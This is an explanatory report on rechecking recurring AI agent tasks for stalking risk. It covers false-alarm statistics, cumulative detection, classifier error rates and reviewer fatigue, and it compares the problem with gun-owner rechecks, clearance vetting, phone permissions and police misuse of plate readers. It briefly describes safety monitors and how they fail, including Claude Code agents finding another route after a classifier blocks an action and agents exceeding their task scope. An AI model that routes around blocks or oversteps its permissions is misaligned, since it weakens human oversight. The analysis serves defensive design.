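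In OpenAI's internal tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% where the danger was to other people and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so it is hard to tell how many dangerous requests still got through. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note that wrongly recorded a threat could matter a great deal to Sam.

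OpenAI's description doesn't mention stalking or scheduled tasks, but a note that a user has threatened a former partner would be useful evidence when checking each run of a task about that partner. The note would also reveal less than the full conversation.

#### Checking on the user's own device

Some ChatGPT tasks run only on the user's computer. A provider could run the check there too, so that Dana's posts and Sam's messages would stay on the computer and the provider would receive only the check's result.

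This would reduce what the company holds, but keeping the whole record on Sam's computer may not reassure Dana. Sam also controls that computer, which makes the verdict less trustworthy. An ordinary computer can usually run only a fairly small model, and Sun and colleagues found that smaller models depended heavily on alarming words, which Sam's task doesn't contain. Tasks that run on the provider's servers while Sam's computer is off would need a different solution.

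#### Keeping only scores

The provider could also keep a risk score for each run and delete everything else. That would protect Dana's details but remove most of the benefit of a cumulative check. Nine of Sam's ten runs would get a low score, and those scores wouldn't show that Dana goes to the same café every Monday. Sumers and colleagues raise the same problem with click farms, where reducing each interaction to a number hides a pattern that appears only across many interactions.

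A possible compromise is to keep a few facts about the kinds of data and tools the agent has used, without the data itself, as Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor does. A version for Sam's task might record whether Sam has learned Dana's address or workplace, and how many regular times and places the reports have revealed. After run 10, the record would read "workplace known, three regular times", which is enough to justify a closer look but wouldn't help anyone find Dana.

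However, the system has to recognise the café to count a second visit. It could store a scrambled code instead of the name. An employee with access to the system could still scramble a list of local cafés the same way and find the match, so the provider would have to restrict access to the codes and delete them after a few weeks.

Written summaries keep more of the meaning. Sumers and colleagues reduced interactions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words) to summaries of a few hundred. Staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. But a summary of Sam's reports would still describe Dana's life, and Anthropic gives summaries the same access controls as the original text. *TRACE (2026)* also warns that rare signs of danger can get lost when a system summarizes a long record. In Sam's case, that sign might be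 one comment that mentions Dana's street.

The provider could avoid part of this problem by having the assistant leave workplaces, addresses and regular meeting places out of its reports on private individuals from the first run. Neither Sam nor the provider would then build up a record of these places. A friend could still hear about Dana's new job, but not the name of the firm.

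## How many false alarms does repeated checking cause, and what does it cost?

Few people whose tasks a provider rechecks are in Sam's position. A football fan who asks for a daily report on one player has a task much like Sam's, and a provider that checks every run has 365 chances a year to mistake that fan for a stalker.

### The chance of at least one mistake

Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of harmless tasks that one check wrongly flags. The fan's task passes a single check with probability 1 − a. If each check makes its mistakes independently of the others, the task passes n checks in a row with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

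1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a is 0.1%, a year of daily runs gives 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or 30.6%.

| False-positive rate of each check | One check at creation | 365 daily runs | 8,760 hourly runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 30.6% | 99.98% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 3.6% | 58.4% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth brings the daily figure down by almost nine tenths, but it doesn't even halve the hourly one.

If each check has a probability a of raising a false alarm, the average gap between false alarms is 1/a checks. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives this rule for control charts, the graphs that factories use to notice when a process has changed. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, the average gap is 1,000 checks, which is nearly three years of daily runs or six weeks of hourly ones.

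To keep the fan's risk of a false alarm at 0.1% over a year of daily runs, the provider would need a check that wrongly flags only about one in 365,000 harmless runs.

### Why real errors repeat

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but real mistakes tend to repeat. In the extreme case, a check based only on the task's wording gives the same result every morning, so a year of daily checks flags the same 0.1% of harmless tasks that a single check would.

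Language models vary a little more than that. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, five times at each of four randomness settings, and classified the answers as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the requests got more than one kind of answer across the five attempts at the lowest setting, and 13% to 24% did at the highest.

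Most verdicts were stable, and the unstable ones clustered where the rules are unclear. Among requests for copyrighted text, 89% got fewer than 16 matching answers out of 20. Larsen tested only harmful requests, and the models were answering them rather than judging someone else's task, so the results are at best a rough guide to how a check would treat harmless tasks.

Suppose false alarms cluster in the 1% of harmless tasks that are borderline, like the worried relative's, and that each check flags a borderline task 10% of the time but never flags the rest. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%. After a year of daily checks, nearly every borderline task has had a false alarm, so about 1% of harmless tasks have been flagged, instead of the 30.6% expected if every task had the same 0.1% chance at each check.

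The total number of false alarms is still the same, because the check flags 0.1% of harmless tasks every morning. But the flagged tasks keep coming from the same borderline group, so each user in that group gets about 36 false alarms a year. A provider could stop flagging a task once a reviewer has cleared it, but that would be another standing approval, which could go out of date like the first.

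The formula is more accurate for checks that receive new information each time, as in breast cancer screening, where every mammogram is a new picture. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) analysed nearly three million examinations in the United States. It found that 8.2% of annual digital mammograms led to a recall for a woman who turned out not to have cancer. It estimated that 56.3% of women would have at least one such recall over ten annual screenings, close to the 57.5% that the formula gives.

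The ten-year figure is partly a projection, because the women averaged only 3.3 examinations each. The risk also differed greatly between groups. Among women in their forties who had a newer three-dimensional scan every year, it ranged from 31% for those with the least dense breasts to 67% for those with the densest.

A provider has the same problem, because the new information that makes a run check useful can also cause it to flag the football fan by mistake.

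### One million tasks

The numbers in this example are invented, and no provider appears to have published real ones. A provider has one million tasks that watch a person, of which 1,000 are abusive from the start and 999,000 are harmless. Each check catches 80% of the abusive tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

A single check at creation gives 800 correct flags and 999 false ones. More than half the flags are wrong, although the check is right about 99.9% of harmless tasks. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

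P(abusive | flag) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

If 0.1% of tasks are abusive (p) and the check catches 80% of those (d), a flagged task has a 44.5% chance of being abusive. If only 0.01% of tasks were abusive, the chance would fall to 7.4%.

People tend to overlook p, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to keep its false-alarm rate to about one in 100,000. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of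 intrusions would still have 58% real alarms. Likewise, a provider with few abusive tasks improves the reliability of its flags more by reducing false alarms than by catching a few more abusers.

With daily checks, the number of harmless tasks flagged at least once in a year depends on how often errors repeat. It is 999 if every verdict repeats exactly, 9,990 in the borderline example and about 305,600 if the errors are independent.

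If another 1,000 tasks are harmless at set-up but turn abusive later, like Sam's in the version of the story where Dana ended the relationship, a creation check can't catch the abuse because it hasn't happened yet. The check's 800 correct flags then cover only 40% of the 2,000 abusive tasks. If a run check had information about the changes and also caught 80% of the added tasks, it would find another 800.

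With independent errors, the provider would wrongly flag about 380 more harmless tasks for each of those 800. If detections were also independent, the checks would eventually catch nearly all 2,000 abusive tasks, and the figure would fall to about 250. In the borderline example, with detection at 80%, it would be about 11. Daily checking could therefore be a reasonable trade-off or a very bad one, and a provider can't tell which until it has measured how often its checks repeat the same errors on the same task.

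### Error rates that developers have measured

The 0.1% in these examples is plausible compared with published systems, though none of those systems is designed to detect stalking.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models that screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The newer version refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic and adds about 1% to computing costs.

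Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, define the 0.05% slightly differently, as the share of all queries the system refused. If some of the refused queries were really about weapons, the rate for harmless queries would be a little lower.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides, in place of the user, whether the agent may carry out an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. A fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and a slower check of the blocked actions reduced this to 0.4%.

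The table shows what each rate would mean for a harmless task that went through 365 independent checks.

| System | False-positive rate | Chance of at least one false alarm in 365 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers, first version | 0.38% | 75.1% |
| Constitutional classifiers, newer version | 0.05% | 16.7% |
| Claude Code, fast filter alone | 8.5% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% | 76.8% |

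A check for stalking would probably make more mistakes than the weapons classifiers, because Sam's request may match a fan's word for word, while a question about nerve agents asks for something different from ordinary chemistry homework.

Very low error rates are also hard to measure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* notes that the 0.38-point rise, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. A provider would have to run a check on about 30,000 harmless tasks without a false alarm to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below 0.01%. The provider would also need to know that those tasks were harmless, which for tasks like the relative's means knowing the people involved.

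### Stricter thresholds

A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the risk score at which a check flags a task. If this cut the false-positive rate to 0.01%, the creation check would wrongly flag about 100 tasks instead of 999. Independent daily checks would wrongly flag about 35,800 in a year instead of 305,600.

The provider would also miss more abuse. Anthropic faced the same tradeoff in Claude Code when it added a slower second check, rather than moving a threshold. The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured those misses on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

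A stricter threshold loses the least obvious cases first. Sam's bland instruction would be among them.

### Adding up weak signals

The provider can wait before responding to a weak signal, instead of acting on every one or ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies with such a waiting time for computer security, where hackers are so rare that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

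A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard method for deciding how long to wait. After each run, the system updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the risk score of the latest run, scaled so that harmless runs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The allowance k makes the total drift back towards zero while scores are ordinary. When the total passes a threshold h, the system flags the task.

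If k = 0.5, h = 5 and the average score of Sam's task rises from 0 to 1 after the break-up, the total grows by about 0.5 each morning. It reaches 5 after about ten runs, even if no single run looks alarming.

SigmaXL, a statistics software company, gives averages of 10.4 runs to detect this rise and 465 runs between false alarms. The 465 applies to the usual chart, which flags falling scores as well as rising ones. A provider that checked only for rises would get about half as many false alarms, or one every 940 runs, which is close to the 0.1% rate used above.

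The table compares this with other rules. The figures are approximate and assume independent, normally distributed scores.

| Rule | Average runs between false alarms | Average runs to notice the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any single run with a very high score | 940 | 52 |
| CUSUM with h = 4 | 340 | 8 |
| CUSUM with h = 5 | 940 | 10 |
| CUSUM with h = 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

At the same false-alarm rate, adding up the scores finds the change about five times as fast as judging each run alone. Raising h from 5 to 8 delays detection by six more mornings and removes about 95% of the false alarms. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting k to half the rise one wants to detect. With that k, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate finds a rise of that size sooner.

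The main drawback is the delay. In the invented ten-run example, Sam knew Dana's workplace and three of Dana's regular times by run 10, about when this CUSUM would have flagged the task. Starting the total at h/2 instead of zero shortens the average wait to 6.4 runs, with slightly more false alarms. But if a single report contains Dana's new address, even a two-run wait is too long, so the provider would need a separate rule for findings like that.

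The provider also has to decide what counts as an ordinary score. If it compares every task with the average task, a journalist whose work always scores a little high will eventually pass the threshold without having changed anything. Comparing each task with its own past avoids this, but it misses a stalker whose task was abusive from the first day. Axelsson points out that when a system learns what is normal for each user, an attacker can gradually teach it to accept misuse.

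### A cheap filter before a costly check

Another remedy reduces the cost of checking more than it reduces false alarms. A cheap filter checks everything and sends only suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate check. The filter doesn't refuse anything itself, so it is acceptable for it to be wrong fairly often.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that filters traffic with a "probe", a small calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while writing an answer. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the whole system used 3.5% of the computing power of the older classifiers. If a provider's probe also passed on 5.5% of 365 million daily run checks, the separate classifier would need to run only about 20 million times.

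The filter has to use very little compute for this to work. In an earlier design, Cunningham and colleagues used as the filter a language model about a third the size of the main classifier. It passed only about 10% of traffic to the main classifier, but it used 77% of the total compute because it ran on all traffic.

The costly check runs only on what the filter flags, so it can't catch anything the filter misses. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on fast safety screening, notes the same limitation. If the filter catches 90% of abusive tasks and the costly check catches 90% of those, together they catch 81%. A filter that looked for alarming words would probably miss Sam's task every morning. A better filter would look for a recurring task about a private individual, or for runs where something relevant has changed.

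The two stages also work better together if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two similar classifiers, apparently because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's. Asking a second, similar model about Sam's sentence would add less than asking a different question, such as what this morning's report reveals.

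### The price of computing and of human review

Safety checks can use a noticeable share of a company's computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that models that reason about the company's safety policies took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI also monitors all tool use by its GPT-6 Astra model outside the company, which takes significant computing power.

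Checking a single task costs little, however. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is a freely available model that judges whether a piece of content breaks a written policy. In April 2026, OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page listed it at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. At those prices, a check that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 costs about a fiftieth of a cent.

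The cost of human review is harder to estimate because companies rarely publish it. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes per task and costs the provider $40 an hour, or $10 per review. The table applies this cost to the million invented tasks, assuming that errors are independent and that each harmless task flagged by a check gets one review.

| | Checks in a year | Computing | Harmless tasks flagged | Reviewing them once |
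|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation check | 1 million | $210 | 999 | $9,990 |
| Alert check, if one run in twenty raises an alert | 18.25 million | $3,830 | About 18,100 | About $181,000 |
| Daily run check | 365 million | $76,650 | About 305,600 | About $3.1 million |

Computing for daily checks costs less than eight cents per task. If each check also read 18,000 tokens of history, it would cost 57 cents per task, still little compared with a monthly subscription. Reviewing the false alarms would take about 76,000 hours, the work of about 48 full-time employees. The choice between one check and daily checks therefore depends much more on the cost of reviewers than of computing.

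If errors cluster on borderline tasks, reviewing each flagged task once costs about $100,000. But the system still raises about 365,000 false alarms a year, and reviewing each one from scratch would cost over $3.6 million whether or not the errors cluster.

Slow checks are less of a problem for scheduled tasks than in a chat. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower checks in the background so that users don't have to wait. Nobody is waiting while a scheduled task runs at dawn, so the provider can start a few minutes early and finish the check before the report is due.

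### How well people review alarms

The calculation also assumes that reviewers stay attentive. Axelsson cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half its warnings are false. In the invented population, 56% of the creation check's flags are false, and the share rises above 99% with independent daily checks.

More recent evidence comes from Claude Code users approving their own agent's actions, rather than from professional reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company paid 1,053 testers to do programming work and replaced one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It reports that testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session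 but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had a stake in this result because it was announcing that the classifier would replace the prompts, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. Even so, the decline over a session should concern any provider that plans to give reviewers hundreds of nearly identical cases a day.

Giving reviewers more information may help them reject unsafe requests. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt and 32.5% when they also saw a log of earlier actions. A display that organised the same facts around their consequences reduced this to 24.2%, though the difference between the display and the log could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. For Sam's task, such a log would also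 show the reviewer where Dana goes.

### Asking the user instead

A provider could save money by asking users to confirm flagged tasks themselves, but this wouldn't stop Sam and would wear out honest users. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read questions that are rarer and matter more to them.

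A provider should not treat a year of confirmations as evidence that a task is harmless. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants approved between 40% and 67% of the actions that went beyond what an agent's task required, depending on how the permissions worked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust.

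Users who get too many prompts also look for ways to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. If a provider asked every football fan to confirm a task each morning, users would soon demand an "always allow" button, which Sam could also use.

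### When the task is a victim's warning

A false alarm means the football fan misses a report and perhaps gets an annoying question. It is more serious for a victim of abuse who wants to know whether a violent former partner is coming back, because the missed report could be the one that would have warned them.

Suppose 1,000 of the harmless tasks are warnings of this kind. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a check at creation would wrongly stop one of them, while the user is there to explain or look for help elsewhere. Independent daily checks at the same rate would wrongly stop about 306 within a year.

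The real rate for this group may well be higher. A victim's instruction is more likely than Sam's to mention violence, an ex or a court, and Sun and colleagues found that many models react strongly to alarming words. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of victims' tasks, 365 independent checks would stop about 974 of the 1,000. The average error rate across all users could still look very low, because victims would be such a small share of them. A provider would have to measure the error rate for victims separately, as Ho and colleagues did for women with different breast density.

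The victim may also not notice that a check has wrongly stopped a warning task. The task is meant to stay silent unless a public post mentions a return, so the victim can't tell a quiet month from a stopped task and may feel safer than before. In Claude Code, when the classifier blocks one action, the agent usually finds another route, so a false alarm only leads to a retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. A warning task may not have another route, because the blocked page may be the only place where the news would appear.

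If every flag stopped a task automatically, the creation check would wrongly stop about 1.25 harmless tasks for each abusive one. Independent daily checks would wrongly stop about 153 for each abusive one, even if they caught all 2,000 abusive tasks. A provider might accept the lower figure, given what stalking can lead to. The higher figure would be much harder to defend to a victim whose warning was wrongly stopped.

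## What happened where one-time checks gave way to continuing ones?

No AI provider appears to have published results from rechecking tasks that watch a person, but other institutions have more experience with continuing checks. California rechecks gun owners, the US government rechecks people who hold security clearances, and phones and police camera systems have also moved toward continuing checks.

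### Gun owners in California

A background check on a gun buyer works like a creation check, because it establishes whether the buyer may own a gun on the day of the sale. It can't account for a restraining order that a court issues against the buyer a year later, when the buyer already has the gun.

In 2006 California began using its Armed and Prohibited Persons System (APPS) to look for people who had lost the right to own a gun but still had one. According to the California Department of Justice's *Armed and Prohibited Persons System Report 2025*, staff run daily queries that compare the state's records of gun owners with new convictions, warrants, mental health events and restraining orders. On 1 January 2026 the database held 3,758,085 known owners. Of these, 27,199 (0.7%) had lost the right to own a gun but, as far as the state knew, still had one.

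Restraining orders applied to 61.9% of the people who joined the list in 2025 but only 17.6% of those on it at the end of the year, because most orders expire much sooner than the ban that follows a felony conviction.

| APPS in 2025 | People |
|---|---|
| Joined the list | 12,035 |
| Left because agents had accounted for all their known guns | 4,461 |
| Left because the ban had expired | 5,892 |
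| Left because they had died | 393 |
| Active cases at the end of the year | 10,893 |
| Pending cases at the end of the year | 16,306 |

More people left the list because their ban expired than because agents had dealt with their guns. Half of the expired bans had lasted 21 days or less, mostly because they came from emergency or temporary orders. An order can therefore expire before an agent visits.

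Active cases are those that agents have yet to investigate or finish, and their number has grown by 22% in two years. Cases are pending when agents have run out of leads, the owner has left California, or only federal law bars the owner from having a gun. State law counts a case as backlogged if agents didn't open it within six months or didn't finish it within six months of opening it. The California Department of Justice can't measure the backlog because its databases don't track the necessary dates.

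The daily query only starts a case. Even for one person with one gun and one restraining order, an analyst has to confirm that the order is still in force and the owner has been served. The analyst then looks for a copy of the order, sometimes by contacting the court, checks the gun's serial number and finds the owner's address. This means searching several databases by hand. Out-of-date records also waste agents' time. In many investigations in 2025, local police had already taken the guns but hadn't recorded it.

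In *Population-level effects on crime of recovering firearms from armed prohibited persons*, Wintemute, Tancredi and colleagues (2024) tested whether all this reduces violence. California couldn't expand APPS everywhere at once, so they randomly assigned 187 cities to get the expansion early and 176 to get it later. They compared monthly counts of murders, robberies and serious assaults involving guns. After adjusting for differences between the cities, they found no significant effect on any of these crimes.

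That result doesn't show that APPS fails to protect the people closest to a dangerous owner. The teams contacted only about a quarter of the eligible people, or 16 in every 100,000 adults. Even a large effect on so few people would barely show in a city's crime figures. Wintemute and colleagues suggest following the individuals instead. UC Davis' *Prospective Evaluation of California's Armed and Prohibited Persons System* is registered to do this, but no results seem to have appeared. An AI provider would face the same difficulty if it judged its run checks by the overall rate of stalking.

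California has much better information than an AI provider. It knows each gun owner's name, date of birth and driving licence number, and it holds the register of restraining orders. But a provider that learns of an order can act on it much more easily, because it can usually stop Sam's task from its own servers, while California has to send agents to look for a gun.

APPS and an AI provider can both miss what isn't in their records. In 2025, 28% of the guns that APPS agents recovered had not been linked to the owner in the database. A provider that stops one task about Dana won't know about another that Sam runs with a different company.

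### Security clearances

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets people who need access to US government secrets. It used to repeat its background checks on about 4 million Defense Department clearance holders every five to ten years, according to Federal Times (2021). If an unreported disqualifying event is equally likely at any time between two investigations, the average delay before the next investigation is half the interval, or two and a half to five years.

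Continuous vetting replaced this system in the early 2020s. Computers now search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records for as long as a person holds a clearance. According to *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, if a record passes a set threshold, the system creates an alert, and an analyst confirms that it concerns the right person, is serious enough and contains something new. Investigators then gather the facts, and according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the agency may work with the holder to fix the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

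DCSA's director at the time, William Lietzau, told reporters in 2021 that the continuous vetting system had found an arrest warrant for attempted murder. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* says the warrant related to an incident on the previous day. DCSA received and confirmed the alert five and a half years before the clearance holder's next reinvestigation. But this is one case that the agency chose to publicise, and it doesn't seem to have published an average.

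It is also unclear how many alerts prove valid. The nearest figures come from ClearanceJobs, a job board that reported on a DCSA briefing. For part of the 2021 financial year, it gives 19,000 alerts about 14,000 contractors, 8,000 of whom had not reported the problem themselves, although the rules require it. That is 57% of the contractors with alerts, though the site says 48%. Some of the alerts about unreported problems may still have been mistaken or trivial.

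DCSA has had trouble keeping up with alerts. Unresolved alert cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. ExecutiveGov reports industry complaints that unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new jobs, and says DCSA sometimes has difficulty reaching the person an alert is about. An honest employee with an unresolved alert is much like the football fan whose task a check has wrongly stopped, except that the employee may lose a job opportunity.

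The government still uses some scheduled checks. DCSA (2026) no longer requires periodic reinvestigations of contractors, but it still makes them update a long questionnaire every five years. The questionnaire can reveal things that no database records, if the person answers truthfully.

A clearance holder has applied for the clearance, proved their identity and accepted a duty to report problems. Most of the 2021 alerts concerned crime or money, which tend to leave official records, whereas Dana's decision to leave Sam creates no such record. The government pays for checks to protect its own secrets, while an AI provider would be paying to protect Dana, who isn't a customer.

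### Phone permissions

Android used to ask people to accept all of an app's permissions when they installed it. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera and colleagues, 2015) reports that earlier research by Felt and colleagues concluded that a phone could grant most permissions automatically but should ask the user about 12 of them (16%) while the app was running. The user can then see what the app is doing and guess why it is requesting the data.

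The 16% is a share of permission types, so it doesn't measure how many prompts a person would see. An app that needs only one of the 12 might still request it hundreds of times a day.

Android and iOS now mostly prompt the user when an app first requests access to something sensitive, such as the phone's location, and let the user grant some permissions for one use only. Android also withdraws permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for months. That wouldn't affect a scheduled task like Sam's, because it runs every morning.

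A decision made at first use can go out of date, just as a check at creation can. Someone may let an app read their location while they look for a restaurant, and the app may later read the same type of data in a different situation, such as in the middle of the night.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera and colleagues (2017) propose that phones use context to decide permission requests. They draw on a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the situation, who is asking and what kind of information it is. The phone would allow requests that were clearly appropriate, block those that clearly weren't, and ask the user only when it couldn't decide. Honest users would then see fewer prompts.

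By this test, Sam's daily report may stop being appropriate when Dana leaves. But an assistant can't detect a break-up the way a phone can detect much of the context it needs, such as whether an app is open on the screen.

The bigger difference is that phone permissions and AI assistant permissions both protect the person who answers the prompt. A system designed to match its user's wishes would learn from Sam's answers that Sam wants the reports and approve them without asking.

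### Police licence-plate readers

Flock Safety sells police forces cameras that record the licence plates of passing cars, along with a searchable database. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 120,000 cameras have been installed since 2017. Officers can enter a plate to see where and when cameras recorded the car, and some have used this to track current or former partners.

*Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (Ingraham, 2026) tallies such cases for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued Flock. The tally had reached at least 47 officers by the time KSL published *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*. Ingraham expects the true number to be much higher because many cases probably remain undetected.

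KSL reports on an officer in Shively, Kentucky. Arizona Daily Star's *Prolific Flock misuser sent to prison* covers an officer in Lufkin, Texas, and KETR's *Former Katy officer faces charges after allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026) covers one in Katy, Texas. Attack of the Fanboy's *A Georgia police chief allegedly tracked his ex-girlfriend's license plate 600 times* summarises a Washington Post investigation. The officers in Shively and Katy have not been convicted.

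| Police force | Searches | How the misuse came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lufkin, Texas | More than 25,000 improper searches from July 2024 | A USA TODAY reporter analysed search logs | Guilty plea and five years in prison |
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 from January into May 2026 | Flock's audit tool flagged the officer | Criminal charges |
| Braselton, Georgia | About 600 | He told his ex-girlfriend that he had used a Flock camera, and she later complained | Arrested, but died before a trial |
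| Katy, Texas | Number not given, over about six months | His ex-wife complained | Criminal charges and a plea of not guilty |

These officers searched repeatedly. A standing alert, which automatically notifies an officer when a camera detects a particular car, would be closer to Sam's task, but none of the reports mentions one.

#### The reason an officer had to give

Flock's system recorded a reason for a search, but an officer could make one up. The Shively officer cited a drug investigation, although the woman he was tracking was not the subject of one. Since December 2025, Flock has required officers to choose a type of offence from a menu. Have I Been Flocked, a campaign site that compiles police search logs, points out that the written explanation became optional at the same time. An officer can now give a false reason with even less effort, by choosing "drugs" from the menu.

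A stated reason works better as a check if someone can compare it with another record. A supervisor in Shively could have found out that no drug case involved the woman. But an AI provider that asked Sam for a reason would usually have nothing to compare it with.

#### Logs that nobody read

In Lufkin, Flock's logs contained the evidence from the start. The officer searched for one plate an average of 20 times a day for three months. The police chief said these searches didn't stand out among the department's legitimate ones, because its audits had covered the department as a whole rather than individual users. The evidence became obvious when a reporter grouped the searches by officer and by plate.

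Public access to the logs seems to have deterred him too. According to the district attorney, he stopped his improper Flock searches in December 2025, when officers realised that outsiders could obtain their search histories. He kept misusing two other police databases until June 2026, so watching one system closely may shift some misuse to other systems.

In the Braselton case, the police chief told his ex-girlfriend in July 2024 that he had looked her up and would never do it again. He then searched for her license plate more than 500 more times. When she applied for a restraining order a year later, the judge refused because she lacked evidence of continuing stalking. She learned the full extent of his searches only afterwards, from the public logs.

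Flock has since made this kind of discovery harder. Colwell (2025), a Flock executive, said in an email that the audits Flock shares across its network would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched or their written reasons. The company said this would protect investigations and officers' safety. Those are real concerns, but the same details had helped outsiders expose misuse that police forces had missed.

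#### What Flock changed in 2026

Flock's "Audit Assistance" tool looks for abnormal searching and alerts an administrator at the police force. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, says the company introduced it 16 weeks before his 13 August announcement, which would be April, but the district attorney in the Lufkin case gives January. By August, more than a third of customers had turned it on voluntarily.

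Langley, who is Flock's chief executive, announced several further changes:

- **Compulsory audits:** every police customer must use Audit Assistance by the end of 2026.
- **Automatic lockout:** if a user's searches meet set criteria for abnormal behaviour, Flock suspends access until an administrator has reviewed them.
- **Case codes:** officers must enter one for every search by the end of the year. They can skip it in an emergency, but Flock will flag the search for review.
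- **Shorter storage:** the default period for keeping plate records falls from 30 days to seven, though existing customers keep their current periods.

The shorter storage period limits how much of someone's past an officer can look up. It does much less to limit an officer who searches every day, because that officer never needs a record more than a day old. Sam's daily task would get around such a limit in the same way.

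The lockout should matter more because it can stop the searches before a busy supervisor gets to the alert. But its value depends on how soon the tool flags them. In Shively, the tool flagged the officer in August, about three months after his last reported search, and police arrested him within a day or so. He ran 241 of the searches during the 20 days a protective order was in force. Police can look up protective orders, but there is no sign that anyone compared this one with the search log at the time.

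The tool may also miss misuse that involves fewer searches. WKBW mentions a former Milwaukee officer who looked up his partner's location 124 times, far fewer than the 25,000 in Lufkin. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, says the tool needs independent evaluation and that officers easily got around earlier requirements to give a reason. Flock's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the tool. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer says the law should require case numbers so the safeguard doesn't depend on one company.

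#### Why the same signal would fail for scheduled tasks

Flock's tool can use the fact that police officers rarely have a good reason to look up the same car 20 times a day. A scheduled task repeats by design, and the football fan's task would produce the same number of visits as Sam's, so the number of visits to Dana's profiles is weak evidence of Sam's motives.

Police officers also use the system for their jobs, and their employer knows who they are, can ask for a case number and can suspend them. Sam has no case number or supervisor, and Sam's reason for being interested in Dana is supposed to be private. Flock's approach would carry over better to changes in behaviour, such as Sam adding a second and third task about Dana.

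### New facts and someone to act on them

A later check helps only if new facts reach it and someone acts on the result. More frequent checking wouldn't have solved the main problem in any of these systems. California already runs its queries every day, but it has only 42 to 44 special agents to follow them up. DCSA's computers produced alerts faster than its staff could resolve them. In Lufkin, the facts were in the log for more than a year before anyone examined the log by user. On phones, the answer comes immediately, but it comes from the person who wants the app to work.

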